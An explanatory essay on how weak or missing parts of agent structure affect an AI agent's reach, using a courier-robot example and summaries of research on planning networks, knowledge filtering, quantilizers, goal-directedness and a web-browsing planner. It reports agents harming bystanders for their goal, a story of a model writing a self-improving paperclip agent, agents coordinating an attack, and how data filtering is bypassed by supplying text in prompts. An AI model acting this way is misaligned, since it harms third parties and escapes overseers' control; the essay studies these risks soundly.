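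Altair's inequality covers every policy that passes the filter, so a single exception would refute it. Wentworth claims only that such systems are very likely to have the structure, which allows for exceptions.

If the conjecture is false in a stronger sense, some systems perform reliably across a wide range of environments without being agents. Dovetail concludes that these systems would be less dangerous, and hopes that understanding them would reduce both the extra cost of building safe AI and the incentive to build dangerous AI.

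A system without agent structure can still cause harm. A table that copied the courier's actions for a day would cancel the same bookings that day. The advantage of such a system is that it may not find a way round an obstacle it has no response for, just as a script that exploits a flaw fails once someone patches that flaw. But a system that performs reliably in a wide range of environments must already have responses to many obstacles. People could also deliberately use such a system to cause harm. Even if safe systems of this kind exist, training may not produce them, and developers would need a way to recognise them.

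*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that language models are already something like this. In this theory, a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. Models' performance should then drop more than people's on rare tasks, such as playing chess with slightly altered rules. The theory is hard to test without a way to measure similarity. Even if it is right, it gives limited reassurance, because a model with enough training data could be competent at many harmful tasks similar to ones it has seen.

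## How incomplete or approximate agent structure changes reach

Altair's proposed degree of agent structure would place every system somewhere between a lookup table and an ideal agent. But real systems fall short of the ideal in different parts, and the effect on reach depends on which part is weak. A weak part can narrow an agent's reach, so that it can't aim at some features of the world. It can make reach uneven, so that the agent steers the same thing well for one goal and badly for another. Or it can leave reach unchanged but make the agent fail more often.

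### World models that predict well and generalise badly

Suppose the courier learned about the lift by predicting whether its doors would open. The doors stay shut both when someone has booked the lift and when it is broken. A model could treat these as one condition and still predict the doors very well. But the courier couldn't rely on that model for the plan to cancel a stranger's booking, because cancelling helps only if the lift works.

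Vafa, Chang and colleagues found shortcuts like this in trained networks in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and r is the distance between them.

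The network's answers didn't follow Newton's law. When Vafa and colleagues searched for the formula that best fitted them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities gave the right law every time.

Their networks for Othello, a board game, chose a legal move about 90% of the time. When the researchers retrained one to reconstruct the whole board, it often got squares wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had kept enough information about the board to predict legal moves, but that may not be enough for a different goal, such as holding the most squares along the edge.

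A list of the domains an agent knows about would not show this kind of unevenness. The Othello networks clearly encode some information about the game, but how much of it they can use depends on the goal. This is consistent with the theorem by Richens and colleagues, which requires competence at many goals, because these networks were trained for only one.

The test measures how a network extrapolates when it learns a new task from a little data, so it could miss a network that represents the board accurately but doesn't use that representation for the new task. The results also may not apply to large language models, because each network was trained on only one kind of data, whereas a large language model has been trained on text that explains Newton's law.

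### Taking knowledge out of the training data

A model can also lack knowledge of a whole subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models that knew ordinary biology but little that was relevant to biological weapons. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of warning words, which was about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest.

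To test the models safely, the researchers used a public set of questions on related but harmless biology. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

The filtering was also hard to reverse. Other methods try to suppress knowledge that a model has already learned, and a few hundred steps of further training usually undo them. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

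But the filtered models regained the missing ability when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered well when given the relevant abstract. A second safeguard, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. No combination of safeguards worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

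Each abstract made its question trivial to answer, even for someone who knew no biology. The filtered models could therefore find an answer in a text, but this isn't evidence that they could carry out a long project in a subject missing from their training.

Filtering limits what a network can aim at unaided, but the reach of an agent built on that network also depends on what the agent can look up. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model with a search tool adds little danger if a person could use the same tool directly. Their argument is reasonable when the worry is a malicious person, but less so when the agent has the harmful goal.

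They also suggest a use for the weakness. A company that keeps a model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive biology only for trusted users. The same model would then have a wider reach with those users than with others.

### How far ahead the search looks

A courier that plans only one action ahead might never cancel the stranger's booking, which would leave the booking system outside its reach even though its model includes that system. The plan takes two steps, a message and then a ride in the lift, and the message alone doesn't move the parcel. If the courier scores each action by whether it delivers the parcel, sending the message scores 0 and taking the lift scores 0.7.

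A good way of judging situations can make up for a short search. If the courier has learned that a free lift gives a 0.95 chance of delivery, it can score the message by the situation the message leads to. A short search can also be enough if the courier's list of actions includes "cancel the booking and take the lift" as a single item. So an agent that looks one step ahead may still carry out long plans.

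A network can learn to plan without engineers building a search into it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck permanently. The network had learned from rewards, with no built-in planner or explicit world model. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read from its internal state, for each square, the direction in which it would later push a box from there. These planned moves spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the network wait before acting.

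To check that the network used the plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the network's internal state to favour the long route. It took the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% after random edits. Edits to the planned path of a box worked 56% to 81% of the time.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, could predict box moves up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy from the state of a similar network. The network sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to improve its plan. They found no sign that it compares several plans and picks the one with the highest value, though they have low confidence in this finding.

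*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of the mechanism. Some of the network's connections encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along a blocked plan and erase its last few steps, so another plan can form. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after the researchers made the connections that extend plans 1.4 times as strong.

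Training can therefore produce planning, at least in a small network. But this isn't the general-purpose search in Dovetail's claim. The network can pursue many arrangements of boxes and targets, but it can't take in a goal about anything else, and it plans 50 steps ahead in a very small world. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### When the search doesn't decide the action

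Earlier evidence of learned planning came from chess. Jenner and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), found that Leela's move-suggesting network takes account of later moves when choosing the next one, but they examined only a single line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead to the seventh move, counting both players' moves, and evidence that the network considers alternative lines. The seventh move seemed close to its limit, and the strength of the effect depended heavily on the type of position.

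A chess network can compute the right move at an intermediate layer and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that *Leela*'s network ranked highest at each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output didn't. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When they shifted its internal state away from safe play, the network recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions.

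The network also estimates the chance of winning from any position. In 97% of these puzzles, its estimate was higher after the right move than after the move it chose, so even a one-step search using this estimate would have preferred the right move.

If an agent with wider reach has a habit that overrides its search, testers could miss dangerous plans that the search finds. A courier might find the plan to cancel a booking but drop it because training had made it prefer familiar routes. It would then behave like a courier that had never found the plan, until new training or a new prompt weakened the habit.

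### Choosing a good plan instead of the best one

Designers can also weaken an agent's optimisation deliberately. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) proposes an agent that starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a careful person might take. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from those.

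Suppose a human courier would take the stairs with probability 0.45, take the lift with probability 0.50 and cancel a booking with probability 0.05. The robot ranks cancelling highest, then the lift, then the stairs. With q = 0.5, it keeps all 0.05 for cancelling and 0.45 of the 0.50 for the lift. Dividing by 0.5 gives a 10% chance of cancelling and a 90% chance of taking the lift. The table shows the results for other values of q, again counting the stranger's loss as 0.5.

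| q | Chance of cancelling | Chance of delivery | Expected loss to the stranger | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the human) | 5% | 0.668 | 0.025 | 0.643 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.725 | 0.050 | 0.675 |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.825 | 0.250 | 0.575 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.950 | 0.500 | 0.450 |

A moderate q is better for people here than either copying the human or always choosing the top-ranked plan. Always taking the lift would be better still, at 0.7, but the robot can't work that out because its utility function leaves out the stranger.

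Taylor's bound limits the harm. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so for any cost c that is never negative:

expected c under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected c under the trusted distribution

With q = 0.5, the stranger's expected loss can at most double, and in the table it does. The bound is appealing because nobody has to list the possible harms in advance.

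Its assumptions are strong, however. The trusted distribution must be safe enough that its expected harm would still be acceptable if multiplied by 1/q. An action must also do no more harm when the robot takes it than when a person does. The bound also covers only a single draw. A robot that draws each of ten steps separately with q = 0.5 could make a harmful sequence 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely.

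Raising q makes harmful plans less likely but doesn't remove them from the robot's reach, which still includes cancelling bookings at every value of q in the table. To rule out cancelling, the designers would have to give it a probability of zero in the trusted distribution.

### Partial agency and short horizons

An agent's values can be incomplete because they leave out some of its effects. In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski discussed systems that optimise through some of their effects on the world but not others. For example, people want a forecaster to make its forecasts accurate by fitting them to the world, not by changing the world to fit them.

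Suppose the courier also has to announce when each parcel will arrive, and earns a point for being right. It announces 11.50 but reaches the door at 11.40. A courier that would use any available means to earn the point would wait outside for ten minutes. A partial agent would knock at once and try to make a better forecast next time. Both couriers can predict that waiting would earn the point, but the partial agent doesn't treat this as a reason to wait. Its forecasts may still change the world as a side effect, for instance if people rearrange meetings because of them.

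An agent with a short horizon doesn't pursue plans whose benefits come late. Suppose the courier could stop to learn how the booking system works, which would cut its chance of delivering today's parcel by 0.1 and raise tomorrow's by 0.25. A courier that cares only about today's parcel wouldn't stop. But if it already knew how to cancel a booking, it would do so, because the benefit comes within minutes. A short horizon discourages an agent from giving up immediate success to gain power or knowledge for later, but it may not keep the agent inside its task domain. The agent may also have a broad world model, since the theorem on myopic agents shows only that they don't need a world model.

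### Goals that change and errors that vary

A language-model agent often takes its goal from a prompt, so the same network may book flights in one conversation and write advertisements in another. Each conversation may use only a small part of the network's reach, so a test in one context can miss most of what the network could steer in others.

Unstable goals disrupt long plans the most. Suppose the courier has an independent 50% chance each day of caring about speed, and must care about it three days in a row to gain control of the booking system. Its chance of succeeding from any given day is one in eight. Cancelling a single booking requires it to care about speed on only one day. An agent with changeable values may therefore be bad at long schemes but still do small harms often.

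*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) examines how much of its ability a language model uses towards a goal it has been given. The researchers measured each model's skill at parts of a task, estimated how well it should do at the whole task, and compared this with its actual performance. If a courier has the skill to deliver 80 of 100 parcels but delivers only 60, something other than skill is holding it back. Most of the models weren't fully goal-directed, and prompts meant to motivate them had only a moderate effect.

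A low score on this measure suggests that an agent is unreliable at its assigned goal. The score doesn't measure how many other goals the agent could pursue, or whether it was pursuing one of them during the test.

Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail consistently or at random. They split a model's error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which differs between attempts. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

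incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose a courier should get out at floor 10. If it always gets out at floor 8, its squared error is 4, all from bias, and its incoherence is 0. If it gets out at floor 8 half the time and floor 12 the other half, its average squared error is also 4, but its incoherence is 1.

Hägele and colleagues found that, across the tasks and models they tested, failures became more incoherent as models spent longer reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied, but in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. They take this as a sign that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

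However, incoherence can rise while a model gets better. If bias² falls from 4 to 0.1 and variance from 4 to 0.4, incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.8, although total error falls from 8 to 0.5. An average over many failures could also hide a few in which a model pursued a wrong goal competently. And a group of agents may act more consistently than its members. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them still worked together for days.

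### A language model that writes an agent

A system may also get its missing parts from outside. In the essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the forum writer Veedrac imagines a very capable language model that seems safe because it isn't an agent. It has no wants and no memory between answers, and it can't do more in one step than a person could think through in about ten seconds.

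A model's owner asks it how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The owner asks for a better way. The model responds with a short program that prompts a language model for ideas and for code to carry out each one, then runs the code. The owner reads the program and decides not to run it.

Veedrac then imagines what might have happened otherwise: the program might have crashed or ordered too many paperclips, or its copies might have started improving the program and coordinating with one another until they formed a powerful system devoted to paperclips. In the story, the model writes the program because training has made it good at finding effective answers, and an agent is an effective way to get paperclips. The model isn't aiming for any of these outcomes. Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from being very good at general tasks, an ability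 that agents merely put into action.

One reader complained that the essay starts from a high-level intuition and presents elaborate explanations of that intuition as an argument. The same reader called the essay's claim that agency is independent of optimisation power clearly false on any reasonable definition of the two terms. The story also skips over its hardest step, in which a system of unreliable programs would have to find and fix its own faults many times before it became dangerous.

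The story is consistent with Dovetail's view that agents are especially dangerous, because the system that does the damage is an agent. Its language model supplies the knowledge, the program a goal and a loop, and the computer the means to act. But it matters where an inspector draws the agent's boundary. An inspector who examined only the language model would find no lasting goal and no way to act, and might wrongly conclude that a system built around it would have little reach.

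The owner in the story is also part of the safeguard, because nothing happens until someone runs the program. Developers remove that protection when they build the loop themselves.

### Adding a planner to a web browser agent

*SIMURA* (Deng, Hou and colleagues, 2025) builds such a loop for browsing the web. At each step, a language model proposes 20 possible actions, which the system groups into distinct options. The language model then predicts the result of each option and rates how far it would advance the goal. The system takes the highest-rated action. It looks only one step ahead, but a step can be as large as "explore the website".

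The researchers tested it on 90 requests for flights that met three to eight conditions, such as a particular route or a non-stop journey. They compared it with the existing web agent BrowsingAgent and with a version of their own system that took the first action proposed. The main tests used GPT-4o in late 2024.

| System | Correct answers | Gave any answer | Stopped for repeating itself | Stopped for action errors |
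|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BrowsingAgent* | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93.3% |
| SimuRA, first proposed action | 14.4% | 16.7% | 44.4% | 1.1% |
| SimuRA, simulated actions | 32.2% | 38.9% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The rise from 14.4% to 32.2% is a fairer measure of the world model's effect than the rise from 0% to 32.2%, because the rest of the architecture is the same. *BrowsingAgent*, which scored 0%, failed mainly because it kept making errors operating the browser, and SimuRA's other components fixed most of these before it simulated anything.

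Even that comparison changes several things at once, because the full system considers many proposals instead of one, predicts their outcomes and rates the results. A version that rated the 20 proposals without predicting their outcomes would help separate these effects. The household experiment by Che and colleagues shows why such a test is needed, since training on mismatched observations made a model much better at chores and worse at predicting.

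The table also suggests that simulation helped the system get stuck less often but did not make its answers more accurate. With simulation, the system reached an answer more than twice as often, and 29 of its 35 answers were right, compared with 13 of 15 without simulation. Another language model judged which answers were correct, which adds some uncertainty.

The benefit was smaller on other tasks. Simulation raised accuracy from 20.2% to 29.8% on questions that required several websites, and success from 19% to 23% on a sample of general web tasks. Both versions had the same browser and could visit the same pages, so these results are evidence that simulation made the system more reliable, but not that it let the system steer anything it couldn't already steer.

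### Why a single score can't predict reach

Suppose we score a courier's world model and planner from 0 to 1 and average the two scores. One courier has a broad model that scores 0.9 and a crude planner that scores 0.3. Another has a planner that scores 0.9 and a model that scores 0.3 because it covers only stairs and corridors. Both average 0.6. If each then installs a perfect planner, the first courier can start cancelling bookings, but the second still can't because its model doesn't include them.

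Using the score of the weakest part would avoid that problem, since an agent can steer something only if its model, search and actions all allow it. But the weakest part may be easy to replace. For example, the filtered models could answer questions on a subject missing from their training when the prompt included a single abstract. Also, not every weak part limits reach. A courier that draws its actions with q = 0.5 can still cancel a booking.

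A flaw in one part of an agent, such as its world model, can make it interfere more. A courier that expects a security guard to come if it cancels a stranger's booking leaves the booking alone, but a courier whose model omits the guard cancels it. On a single scale of agency, the courier with the worse model would rank lower, although it is the only one that disturbs the stranger.
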